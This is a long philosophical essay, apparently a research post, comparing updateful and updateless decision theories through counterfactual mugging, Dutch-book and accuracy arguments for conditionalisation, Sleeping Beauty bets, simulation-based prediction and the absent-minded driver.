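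To see what partial weight would do, suppose that an agent counts a dollar on the side that didn't come up as w times a dollar on the side that did, and that its two answers are not linked. With a fair coin, w is 1 for a UDT agent and 0 for an updateful one. Paying on tails costs $100 on tails and brings $10,000 on heads, so the agent pays if w is above 0.01. Paying has the same effects in counterfactual mugging, so an agent that escapes the loss in Leong's game by giving weight to the other branch will also pay Omega there.

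Partial weight protects the agent only at some prices. If w is 0.1 and Omega asks for $2,000 on each side, the agent refuses both times and gets nothing, although always paying would have brought it $8,000 whichever way the coin landed. An agent with w above 1 will sometimes pay more than $10,000 on each side for a reward of $10,000. If the agent treats heads and tails alike, only w = 1 avoids a sure loss whatever the price.

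This suggests a better argument than the one Leong gives:

1. A rule is defective if following it leaves you worse off, however the coin lands, than another rule you could have followed.
2. When your two answers are not linked, you can avoid this at every price only by giving both sides equal weight.
3. Someone who gives both sides equal weight pays Omega.

The argument does not use an average as a premise, but its second step assumes that the agent treats heads and tails alike. An agent could avoid these losses by always counting money on tails 200 times as heavily as money on heads, whichever side came up. It would then refuse Omega after tails. This would be a strange way to treat a fair coin, but the mistake would not lead to a sure loss.

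The refuser can also reject the first step by saying that a rule should identify the best act in the situation he is in, and that a bad result from two such choices is no more a defect than it is when two strangers make them. Or he can accept the first step and follow Gauthier's test, which avoids these losses without giving any weight to what he would have received on heads. A payer would need an objection to this test other than that it lets people refuse Omega.

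Cousin_it tried to make paying a sure gain in counterfactual mugging itself by adding a bet. Before the toss, an agent who will pay Omega if asked bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads he receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, and on tails he wins the bet and pays Omega $100, so he gains $4,950 either way. No bet gives an agent who refuses to pay that much on both heads and tails. Leong objected that the agent in Nesov's version hears nothing before the toss. An updateful agent with advance notice would commit to paying and could then place the same bet, so the bet adds nothing to the case for committing in advance.

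### How the case fares on the four tests

An updateful reasoner can accept Leong's payoff table before deciding whether to pay Omega, and can see that always paying leaves people richer in whichever branch they are in. The argument therefore passes the first test and avoids the circularity of the appeal to the average. It also covers people who first hear of the game after the toss, since the reward depends on how they would have answered in the other branch and not on any earlier commitment. But these people are playing Leong's game, not Nesov's, so the argument fails the second test.

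The argument would not justify every rule. The man who goes by the alphabet wins $9,900 here because "hand over" still comes before "keep". But he would also choose "burn the money" over "keep it", which would leave him worse off whatever happens.

Leong's game differs from counterfactual mugging on the fourth test, because he changed the facts so that the agent can get $10,000 on tails. He said that paying in his game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the mugging, but he thought the game removed the main objection to doing so. It does refute the claim that what you would have *done* on heads cannot matter once you know the coin landed tails. Someone facing Nesov's mugging can give up that claim and still say that what they would have *received* on heads doesn't matter, because in Leong's game an updateful agent whose answers on heads and tails are linked pays for money it actually gets.

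## Whether updating itself is justified from the earlier standpoint

Someone who keeps his $100 after tails updates his beliefs on what he has seen and chooses by the updated beliefs. The best-known arguments for updating rely on the standpoint of a person who has not yet seen the evidence. The case for paying Omega relies on the same standpoint, which he dismisses once the coin has landed. Unless he has some other reason to update, he seems to accept ex ante value when it supports updating and to reject it when it favours paying.

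### Planning to update

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The standard rule for revising credences is *conditioning*. When you learn E, your new credence in any claim should equal your earlier credence in that claim on the supposition that E is true. Suppose a gardener thinks in the afternoon that if the evening forecast includes a frost warning, the chance of frost is 60 per cent. If she then hears a warning and updates by conditioning, her credence in frost will be 60 per cent.

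One argument for conditioning is that if she plans to update differently, she can be sold bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose that she plans to move to only 40 per cent after a warning. In the afternoon, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if there is frost, with a refund if there is no warning. He also sells her a ticket for 3 cents that pays 10 cents if there is a warning. Both prices are fair by her own beliefs. If no warning comes, she loses 3 cents. If one does, she gains 7 cents on the second ticket, but she now values the first at only 40 cents and sells it back to him at that price, so she ends up 13 cents down. She could have avoided the loss by planning to move to 60 per cent.

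Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, defines it as a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one, even when fully informed about them, but which together guarantee a loss. Economists tend to make the same case in terms of dynamic consistency, which Hanany and Klibanoff call "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". Weinstein (2012) connects the two arguments by showing that, in his setting, an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

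Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue from accuracy instead of money. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between your credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if there is frost and 0 if there isn't. By the gardener's afternoon beliefs, if the warning comes, a plan to move to 40 per cent has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28. A plan to move to 60 per cent has an expected inaccuracy of 0.24, the lowest possible. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy, provided that accuracy is measured so that a person with any given set of probabilities expects those probabilities to be the most accurate.

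Both arguments concern what the gardener should plan in the afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes the claim that she should plan to condition from the claim that she should actually condition in the evening. It lists Greaves and Wallace's result as an argument only for the plan.

### Why the best plan is usually to update

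The same reasoning applies to acts. Suppose covering her seedlings costs the gardener $10, and a frost will destroy $50 worth of them if she leaves them uncovered. If there is no warning, she thinks the chance of frost is 1 in 35. She has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Expected cost if warned | Expected cost if not warned | Expected cost in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only if warned | $10 | $1.43 | $4 |
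| Always cover | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Never cover | $30 | $1.43 | $10 |
| Cover only if not warned | $30 | $10 | $16 |

The last column is the average of the middle two, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. She can find the policy with the lowest average by taking the smaller figure in each middle column, which is what she would do if she waited for the forecast, updated, and then chose.

In general, let π be a policy, o an observation and P the prior. The ex ante value of the policy is:

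V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[U | o, π], summed over all the possible observations o.

Suppose two conditions hold. First, the probability of each observation is the same whatever the policy. Second, the expected utility after an observation o depends only on π(o), the act that the policy assigns to o. Each term in the sum that gives a policy's ex ante value then depends only on the act assigned to that term's observation, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Since P(o) is fixed, this means choosing, for each o, the act with the highest expected utility given o. An agent who updates and then chooses the best act will therefore carry out the policy with the highest ex ante value.

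*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a version of this proof, due to Peter Brown, that works for any utility that depends on the act and the state of the world. Greaves and Wallace's theorem is the special case in which the "act" is adopting a set of credences and the utility is accuracy. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gives a proof that also works term by term and points out that the proof assumes the choice of updating rule does not affect the state of the world.

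Omega's game breaks the second condition, because the act assigned to tails also decides the payoff on heads and so appears in both terms. Choosing the best act given tails no longer maximises the sum, and the proof gives no support to updateful choice here. (Parfit's hitchhiker breaks the first condition, because her chance of ever reaching town depends on what she would do there.)

Accuracy arguments can fail in the same way. Suppose Omega is going to show you how the coin landed. If it landed heads, Omega will also tell you the answers to ten yes-or-no questions on which your credence is 50 per cent, provided that you would have kept your credence in heads at 50 per cent had you seen tails. This policy lowers your accuracy by 0.25 if the coin lands tails and raises it by 2.5 if it lands heads. The plan with the highest expected accuracy is therefore to keep your credence at 50 per cent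 even after seeing tails.

Hardly anyone would say that you should stay undecided about the coin while you are looking at it. You might wish you were someone who would, just as you might wish you could intend to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. But if you should still believe that the coin landed tails, expected accuracy before the toss can't be the whole reason for updating on what you see.

### The charge against the refuser

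A payer can turn the ex ante arguments for updating into an argument for paying:

1. The reason to update on evidence is that a policy of doing so has the highest ex ante value.
2. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying has the highest ex ante value.
3. So the reason to update in ordinary cases is a reason to pay Omega.

This argument is better than the bare appeal to the average. An updateful reasoner who defends updating with Dutch books or expected accuracy already accepts the first premise, and he came to accept it without thinking about Omega. The argument doesn't change his preferences or the facts of the case. It also wouldn't justify an arbitrary rule, since the man who goes by the alphabet would do badly in the garden.

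The argument less clearly covers someone born into the problem. The refuser can say that ex ante value tells him what to plan, and that he had no chance to plan before the toss. But this reply runs into a gap that the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out. If ex ante value bears only on plans, it gives the gardener a reason in the afternoon to plan to update, but no reason to update in the evening. Anyone who uses ex ante value to justify updating itself needs a further premise connecting good plans with later conduct, and that premise would also help the payer.

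A person who never planned for some piece of evidence still ought to update on it. To explain this by ex ante value, the refuser would have to appeal to a prior that the person might have planned from but didn't. Philosophers do something similar when they describe beliefs as the result of conditioning an initial set of credences on all of one's evidence. Briggs remarks that people have no credences that come before their evidence, and suggests that one might treat the initial set as fictitious. If the refuser allows a fictitious earlier standpoint to justify his current beliefs, he can hardly object to the payer's use of one merely because nobody ever occupied it.

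So the charge is a good one against anyone who holds the first premise, but an updateful reasoner can give that premise up.

### Updating without the earlier standpoint

Many philosophers never held that the justification for updating comes from the earlier standpoint. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he has convinced anyone that a particular updating rule is correct, even though both the accuracy argument and the betting argument support it. Most of the philosophers he talked to think that rationality means proportioning one's beliefs to one's present evidence, and that past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. On this view, someone looking at a coin that shows tails should believe it landed tails because he can see it, and he doesn't need a proof about plans.

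Formal arguments can also start after the evidence has arrived. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed one in 2010, which Pettigrew later abandoned and then took up again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). You choose your new credences by using your old ones to calculate expected accuracy, summing only over the possible worlds that your evidence leaves open. With a suitable measure of accuracy, conditioning is again the best way to update.

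The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had objected that the usual defences of expected utility do not support adding up over only some of the worlds. Pettigrew answers by adapting results from Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran, who start from given probabilities and utilities and lay down conditions on how to rank options. Two of the conditions are substantial:

- *Dominance*: if one option is better than another in every world compatible with your evidence, prefer it.
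- *Trade-off indifference*: suppose two options differ only in two equally probable worlds compatible with your evidence. If one option is better in the first world by as much as it is worse in the second, be indifferent between them.

The other conditions are that any option is at least as good as itself, that the ranking is transitive, and that the ranking doesn't depend on how finely you describe the worlds. Together, the five conditions imply that you should maximise expected utility over the worlds your evidence leaves open.

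Gallow also asked why someone who cares only about accuracy should disregard a world just because the evidence excludes it. Pettigrew answers that she cares about how accurate her credences actually are, and the evidence tells her which worlds are not actual. He adds that she should condition on the evidence even if she received it against her will, so his argument covers agents who are born into their problems.

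A refuser who justifies updating in this way never appeals to ex ante value, so the payer can't accuse him of relying on it and then abandoning it. But he can't use the argument to persuade a payer either. After tails, keeping the $100 is better than paying in every world consistent with the evidence. Dominance alone therefore implies that he should refuse, and the other four conditions aren't needed. A payer has no reason to accept Dominance for acts unless he already thinks that what would have happened on heads is irrelevant.

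Gallow's own solution sums over all the worlds but changes what you value, so that every set of credences counts as equally good in a world your evidence has excluded. A refuser who copied this would say that the victim stops caring about the $10,000 once he sees tails. That would explain his refusal, but only by changing his preferences.

### Believing tails and paying anyway

A payer can agree with everything Pettigrew says about belief. A follower of UDT can see that the coin landed tails, be certain of it, bet on it at any odds, and still hand over the $100 because the policy of paying had the highest expected value under the prior. Even a successful argument for updating beliefs therefore doesn't justify refusing to pay. The refuser also needs a reason to choose by the updated beliefs.

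In everyday life, the second rule seems to follow from the first, because people have little use for beliefs they don't act on. The derivation explains why, since choosing by updated beliefs carries out the best policy when its two conditions hold. Payers therefore recommend it in those cases too. The refuser needs an argument that still works when the conditions fail.

Dominance would supply one, if the payer accepted it, because it applies to evidence directly. In a comment on Pettigrew's post, Gallow described a rescuer who has evidence that some trapped miners are in shaft A but, perhaps through distraction, hasn't taken it in. She still thinks shaft B is just as likely, and blocking neither shaft against the flood is best by those credences. She should block shaft A according to Dominance. Pettigrew accepted this result. He thinks that acting on irrationally formed credences is not fully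 rational, even if it maximises expected utility by those credences.

One might instead treat beliefs and acts differently from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein argue that different decision principles govern the two, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world while acts are supposed to change it. They were discussing cases in which someone makes a claim true or false depending on how strongly you believe it. A payer could use this idea to explain why he goes by ex ante value when he hands over the money but not when he forms a belief about the coin. The refuser could use it to deny that he is inconsistent, since an ex ante argument for updating beliefs was never about acts.

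### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The Sleeping Beauty problem tests whether choosing by updated beliefs can go wrong. On Sunday, researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows this procedure, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is.

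*Halfers* think that her credence in heads on waking should be one half, as it was on Sunday. *Thirders* think it should be one third, because there are two awakenings on tails and only one on heads. Briggs devised a pair of bets that cause trouble for thirders who follow EDT. Anthony DiGiovanni restates the bets in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) and argues that these thirders are not necessarily making a mistake.

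The researchers offer Beauty the first bet on Sunday, and the second every time she wakes. The table gives her winnings in dollars, where ε is a small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Waking bet, each time | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Number of waking bets | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On Sunday, heads and tails are equally likely, so the first bet has an expected value of ½(15 + 2ε) + ½(−15 + ε) = 3ε/2. The bet is slightly favourable whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder.

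On waking, she can be sure that she will choose the same way each time she wakes, because her beliefs and her way of deciding will be the same. For an EDT agent, accepting the bet now is therefore evidence that on tails she accepts it twice, for a total of 10 + 2ε. If she is a thirder, she values accepting at ⅓(−20 + ε) + ⅔(10 + 2ε) = 5ε/3, so she accepts. (Briggs's thesis gives 3ε here, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) She has now taken every bet offered and loses 5 − 3ε dollars whichever way the coin landed. If ε is 30 cents, she values Sunday's bet at 45 cents and the waking bet at 50 cents, but together they lose her $4.10.

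Beauty knows all the terms of Briggs's Dutch book from the start, so her loss isn't due to deception by the bookmaker. Briggs rejects an earlier Dutch book against thirders, in which the bookmaker offered the second bet only on Monday. If Beauty knew that, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and if she didn't, she would lose because of her ignorance.

The trouble comes from combining EDT with thirding. An EDT halfer values the waking bet at −5 + 3ε/2 and refuses it. A CDT thirder counts only the current bet, values it at −10/3 + ε, and also refuses. An EDT thirder gives the second awakening extra weight twice, first by raising her credence in tails and then by doubling the stakes. One of DiGiovanni's critics argued that an agent can make either adjustment but not both.

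### A loss foreseen on Sunday

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, because by her Sunday beliefs taking both bets guarantees a loss. An updateful agent makes the best choice available to her, and on Sunday she can choose to commit, after which nobody can exploit her.

If she can't commit, she wakes up thinking that tails is twice as likely as heads, and given those beliefs, the second bet is good. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it, whether or not she took the first. Both bets together were a sure loss from her Sunday standpoint, but she no longer has that standpoint. He compares this to refusing Omega when one is born into the problem.

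The arithmetic makes his reply more convincing than it first sounds. Suppose that ε is 30 cents and Beauty has already taken Sunday's bet. If she accepts the waking bet, she finishes $4.10 down. If she refuses, she finishes $15.60 up on heads or $14.70 down on tails. By her waking credences, the expected value of refusing is ⅓ × 15.60 − ⅔ × 14.70 = −$4.60. She therefore accepts a sure loss that is smaller than the loss she expects from refusing. She bet on heads, now thinks heads is unlikely, and pays to get out of the bet.

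By her Sunday beliefs, accepting the waking bet costs her $4.55 on average even if she never makes Sunday's bet. Sunday's bet only spreads this loss evenly between heads and tails, much as cousin_it's side bet spread the payer's gain in counterfactual mugging. This makes the loss certain and the case vivid, but anyone who thinks that Sunday's valuation has no authority on Monday can dismiss a certain loss for the same reason as an average one.

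Beauty's case differs from counterfactual mugging, however. DiGiovanni says that the world in which the coin fell the other way "simply doesn't exist". That is a reason to disregard Omega's $10,000, but Beauty has lost her $4.10 in the world that does exist. To defend her, he has to rely on her waking beliefs being right. It is odd that these differ from her Sunday beliefs, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and hold them.

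So one could blame the loss on her beliefs rather than on updateful choice. Schwarz finds that the plan with the highest expected accuracy has Beauty give heads a credence of one half when she wakes on Monday. Yet he agrees with thirders that her evidence on Monday supports one third. If he is right, the plan with the highest expected accuracy can conflict with present evidence even when no predictor is involved. Someone who defends updating on both grounds will then have to decide which matters more.

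Becoming a halfer would not protect an EDT agent in every case. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant in which EDT agents lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. (CDT thirders do better: *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that they get the best ex ante payoff when the payoffs from separate awakenings simply add up.)

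DiGiovanni adds a case of his own. You are in a room with nine other people. God tosses a fair coin and puts a red jacket on one person chosen at random if it lands heads, or on everyone if it lands tails. Anyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. You are wearing one. Suppose you don't think this makes tails more likely, since someone was going to get a jacket either way. If you care only about your own money, the deal seems to be worth $2 to you. Before the toss, a plan to accept the deal was worth −25 cents, because you had only a 1-in-20 chance of gaining $5 and a 1-in-2 chance of losing $1. Here the person who declines to update is the one who departs from ex ante value.

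DiGiovanni concludes that we should not choose our beliefs to make our bets turn out well. He says it would be bizarre if the credence Beauty should have in tails depended on whether she follows CDT or EDT, or on how selfish she is. A defender of UDT can agree, because under UDT Beauty can work out the best policy directly and carry it out whatever she believes on waking, so she doesn't need to adjust her credences to produce it.

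### Ex ante value as bedrock

DiGiovanni considers the reply that decisions just should be optimal by some prior, "as a bedrock principle". He calls this Normative Updatelessness and says he can't show that anyone who accepts it is wrong. But he thinks it makes the Dutch book argument trivial. The argument seemed to show that an updateful Beauty was making a mistake by a standard she could recognise. With Normative Updatelessness as a premise, it shows only that people who accept an updateless standard should not act like updateful agents.

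He is right about that version of the argument, which has the same fault as the appeal to the $4,950. The loss of $4.10 can't be independent evidence for the premise if it counts against Beauty's choice only when we judge that choice from Sunday's standpoint.

The payer could instead appeal to dynamic consistency. If Beauty would commit on Sunday to act as though she were not a thirder, it is hard to see how she accepts thirding, and it is inconsistent of her to bet like a thirder whenever she has failed to commit. DiGiovanni answers that she uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make. Her beliefs about the coin therefore guide her betting unless she has already bound herself, in which case she has no bet left to decide on. This removes the inconsistency, as long as we don't expect her to agree with her earlier self about acts that are still open to her.

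In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni says that we shouldn't expect agents to be dynamically consistent. He adopts Hedden's time-slice view, and holds that your selves at different times are no more a single decision-maker than you and other people are. This may be too strong for Beauty, whose Sunday and Monday selves share the same money and want the same thing for it. But a payer who objects to DiGiovanni's view has to defend a claim about persons over time, and can't simply point to the money Beauty lost.

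DiGiovanni also has a basic principle, that one should maximise expected value according to one's updated beliefs. He finds this intuitive independently of any Dutch book, and he is willing to accept it as an axiom even for a one-off decision. If he offered the axiom to a payer as a reason not to pay, that argument would be trivial too. But he mostly uses it to explain why he isn't persuaded, and for that he only needs to show that his view is coherent.

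### An agent that makes only one decision

The payer's principle recommends the policy with the highest *expected* value under the prior, but the usual reasons for caring about expected value may not be available to an updateless agent. DiGiovanni doesn't discuss this weakness.

Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* outlines a well-known defence of maximising expected utility. If you don't maximise it, your preferences violate certain axioms, and if they do, you are disposed to make a sequence of choices that leaves you worse off than you could have been. The second step is about whether several choices fit together, but contributors to LessWrong have pointed out that an ideal updateless agent makes only one. It picks a policy and then carries it out, so no later decision can clash with the first. One comment under *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*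 describes utility theory as "so obviously correct if you haven't thought about updatelessness", then calls it a theoretical mistake.

An updateless agent might be able to violate expected utility without ending up worse off. Machina's mother prefers to toss a coin to decide who gets a treat, which doesn't fit expected utility over who gets it. If she were updateless, she would choose the policy "toss once and give the treat to the winner" and then follow it, so her preference would never leave her worse off.

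An agent that always carries out its original policy is consistent over time, however it ranked the policies. This answers one contributor's objection that an updateless agent must satisfy the axioms to be consistent over time. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that preferences sensitive to ambiguous probabilities must violate either dynamic consistency or a principle called consequentialism, which is close to separability. An updateless agent has given up separability, so it can keep such preferences and stay dynamically consistent.

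Payers therefore face a charge that mirrors the one against refusers. A payer who defends expected value with money pumps like Gustafsson's relies on separability, then rejects it when he hands over the $100.

An updateless agent that doesn't maximize expected value might not pay. If it ranks policies by their worst outcome, it adopts a policy of refusing and sticks to it, because paying could leave it $100 down and refusing couldn't. A less cautious agent might start from a policy's worst outcome and add only a quarter of the possible improvement when there is an even chance of getting it. At Nesov's stakes, this agent values paying at −100 + ¼ × 10,100, or $2,425, so it pays. If Omega asked for $9,000 instead of $100, the same agent would value paying at −$4,250 and refuse, although the ex ante expected value of paying would still be $500.

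The payer therefore needs a defence of expected value that works for a single choice. *On expected utility, part 2* defends it informally for long shots by arguing that a win can be valuable enough to justify a probable loss. Before the toss, this is a good reason to adopt a policy of paying. The reason is harder to offer to someone who has seen tails, because the same essay stresses that the actual outcome is what matters.

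Peterson and Easwaran's conditions are more useful to him, since they concern one ranking made at one time. He can apply them to policies and count every world as open, as it was before the toss. Compared with a sure gain of $4,950, paying is better by $5,050 on heads and worse by $5,050 on tails, so by trade-off indifference the two are equally good. The sure $4,950 beats refusing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is better by Dominance, and paying is therefore also better than refusing. An agent that ranks policies by their worst outcome will reject trade-off indifference, but most updateful reasoners would accept it when deciding whether to bind themselves on Wednesday. After the coin lands tails, they will apply the same conditions to the tails worlds alone and keep the $100.

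## Paying because one may be simulated or cares about the other outcome

Without changing how it chooses, an updateful agent might pay Omega after tails if it suspected that Omega was simulating it or if it cared about what happens on heads. These are two of Stastny's four motivations.

### Answering as Omega's copy

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by running a copy of you and watching what it does. You then couldn't tell whether you were the copy. Cooper and colleagues calculate what a CDT agent should do if it gives each possibility a credence of one half. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If it is the real person, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

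Omega could use the same method. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, it runs a copy of you, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, and sees whether the copy pays. Let q be your credence that you are this copy, and suppose you care about the real person's money. Paying earns the real person $10,000 if you are the copy and costs you $100 if you are not. Paying is therefore better when 10,000q exceeds 100(1 − q), or equivalently when q exceeds 1/101. If Omega runs the copy before the toss, a copy that pays earns the $10,000 only half the time, so q has to exceed 1/51.

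Thirders can work out q using *generalised thirding*, which extends their answer to Sleeping Beauty by giving each position you might be in a credence proportional to the expected number of times someone occupies it. If Omega runs the copy only on heads, one copy hears the request on heads and one real person hears it on tails, so your credence in being the copy is one half. For a CDT agent, paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, which equals its ex ante value.

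The match also holds for less reliable predictors. Suppose that on heads Omega runs a copy with probability s and otherwise guesses at random. Then q is s/(1 + s), and paying is better when s is above 1 per cent. When s is 1 per cent, Omega predicts correctly 50.5 per cent of the time. Above that same accuracy, paying has the higher ex ante value.

So a CDT agent that has had no chance to commit can agree exactly with UDT on how much to pay, but it does so by giving up its belief that the coin landed tails. If the agent is the copy, the coin landed heads, so an agent that sets q at one half again thinks heads and tails are equally likely. It has updated on hearing "tails", but it no longer treats the word as evidence about the coin.

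### Whether there is a copy, and what it wants

Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny points out that the simulation argument subtly violates this stipulation, because Omega tells the copy that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If Omega never lies to anyone, hearing "tails" proves that you aren't the copy, so q is zero. If Omega is honest only with real people, you can't rely on what it says until you know that you are real.

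A person who actually met Omega could hardly be 99 per cent sure that it never deceives its copies, and might sensibly pay for that reason. But the person in Nesov's thought experiment knows that Omega never deceives them, so he doesn't have this reason to pay.

Prediction also may not require a copy. A mother can often predict that her son will refuse spinach without creating a copy of him. Omega might likewise rely on psychology or statistics, in which case its accuracy would be little evidence about s. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. If what you are depends only on how you behave, and the prediction always matches your behaviour, you might treat it as an exact copy of you. That seems hard to believe of a prediction like the mother's. Still, the threshold for paying is so low that someone could strongly doubt the suggestion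 and pay anyway.

A low credence isn't enough to justify paying higher prices. An agent whose credence q is 5 per cent will pay Omega at most about $526 (10,000 × 0.05/0.95), whereas a UDT agent would pay any sum below $10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the copy wants the real person to have the money. A selfish copy that Omega will switch off in a minute gains nothing by paying. Stastny describes a subtler problem, using an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega could learn how this agent makes decisions by simulating a version that wants staplers and offering it staplers. An agent that wants paperclips then knows that it isn't the copy, and the copy doesn't want to produce paperclips. This is mainly a problem for CDT agents, since an EDT agent can still treat its own answer as evidence of how the other version answers. Omega may also use a rough copy, because simulating a very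 complex agent in full takes a lot of computation, and a rough copy might answer differently.

The argument may not apply if Omega uses a digit of pi. Suppose you have worked out that the digit is even, and Omega would have paid you only if it were odd. There is no world where the digit is odd, so no copy of you can live in one. You might still be a copy whose arithmetic Omega has tampered with, so that an odd digit looks even to you. Stastny allows that a simulator could sometimes fool us like this, but doubts that this covers every case. You have less reason to pay as you become more certain of your calculation.

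### The absent-minded driver

The agreement between CDT and thirding goes back to a puzzle that involves no predictor, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In the version in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2024), a man is driving home along a highway with two exits that look alike. The first exit leads to a scary road, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he reaches a motel, worth 1. When he comes to an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

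He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but he can choose at random. If he continues with probability p at any exit he sees, the plan has an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + p². This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3.

Suppose for simplicity that the driver had planned always to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he is tempted to change his plan. Battigalli (1997) notes that Piccione and Rubinstein found such cases striking because the driver's preferences over outcomes stay the same throughout, yet he may not want to carry out the plan that was best at the start.

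Whether the driver is tempted to abandon the best plan depends on how he forms beliefs about where he is and how he uses them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to pair a rule for belief with a decision theory. One pairs EDT with *generalised double halving*. Under this rule, the driver keeps the probability he gave to each complete journey, as long as it includes an exit like the one he sees, and divides that probability evenly among the exits on the journey. Every journey includes at least one exit, so seeing one rules nothing out. Under EDT, he treats his choice now as evidence of his choice at the other exit, so he values continuing with probability p at 4p(1 − p) + p², just as he did before setting out, and chooses p = 2/3.

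The other pairing combines CDT with generalised thirding. The driver always reaches the first exit, and if he expects to continue two-thirds of the time, he reaches the second two-thirds as often. He therefore has credence 0.6 that he is at the first exit and 0.4 that he is at the second. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. If he continues at the first exit, he goes on to the second with his plan unchanged, which is worth 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan.

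Milano and Perea say that the driver *is* tempted to leave for certain, even when he had planned to continue two-thirds of the time. That is true if the alternative is to continue at both exits, which is worth only 1. Under the different way of updating that they defend, he continues about 53 per cent of the time, and they argue that only this choice protects him from a sure loss. Thirding combined with EDT gives the same figure. Judged before he sets out, this choice is worth about 1.28, slightly less than the 4/3 his original plan is worth.

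With different payoffs, combining CDT with thirding can lead to a worse plan. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, so that the best plan is always to continue. A CDT thirder who expects to leave at every exit is sure that he is at the first one. He expects that if he continues, he will leave at the second and get nothing, so he leaves now and gets 1. His reasoning supports the plan he already had, even though always continuing would get him 2. An EDT agent compares leaving at every exit with continuing at every exit, and so drives on to the motel.

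### How far CDT can go

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when every choice that matters comes from an exact copy of the agent, CDT with generalised thirding always permits the ex ante best policy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the result extends to predictors and other people whose behaviour depends on yours in more complicated ways. They find that it does under certain conditions:

- If the other party's behaviour is a polynomial function of the agent's probabilities, with no negative coefficients, a fixed number of copies can reproduce it exactly. Thirding over the copies then works as before.
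- If the dependence is merely continuous, models with more and more copies can approximate it. Some sequence of policies that CDT permits in these models approaches the best ones.
- If the dependence is differentiable, the agent can assign itself suitable credences without supposing that anyone runs copies.

In each case, they also assume that separate choices are random independently of one another.

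One of their examples shows that "permits" is a weak word here. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora must choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's as if, for each choice, Theodora ran three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea therefore has credence 6/7 that she is one of the six copies and 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea.

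CDT then permits her to never cooperate, to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, or to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. Before the game, these policies are worth roughly 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively, so the third is the best available to her and the second is the worst. CDT permits all three because it requires only that she could not gain by changing one choice while the rest stay the same. The worst policy meets this requirement as well as the best because, at both, a small change in how often she cooperates makes almost no difference to the policy's value.

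The method may fail altogether when small changes in the agent's policy can cause sudden jumps in someone else's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT rejects the best policy whichever reasonable theory of self-location the agent uses. They count a theory as reasonable, roughly, if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

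The assumption about independent randomness matters too. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A predictor runs a copy of you and puts $3 in the box that the copy leaves, or in one chosen at random if the copy takes neither. If your random choices always match the copy's, you can never win, and the best policy is to take neither box. But if you expect the copy to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so a CDT agent with any credence in being the real person will want to buy one.

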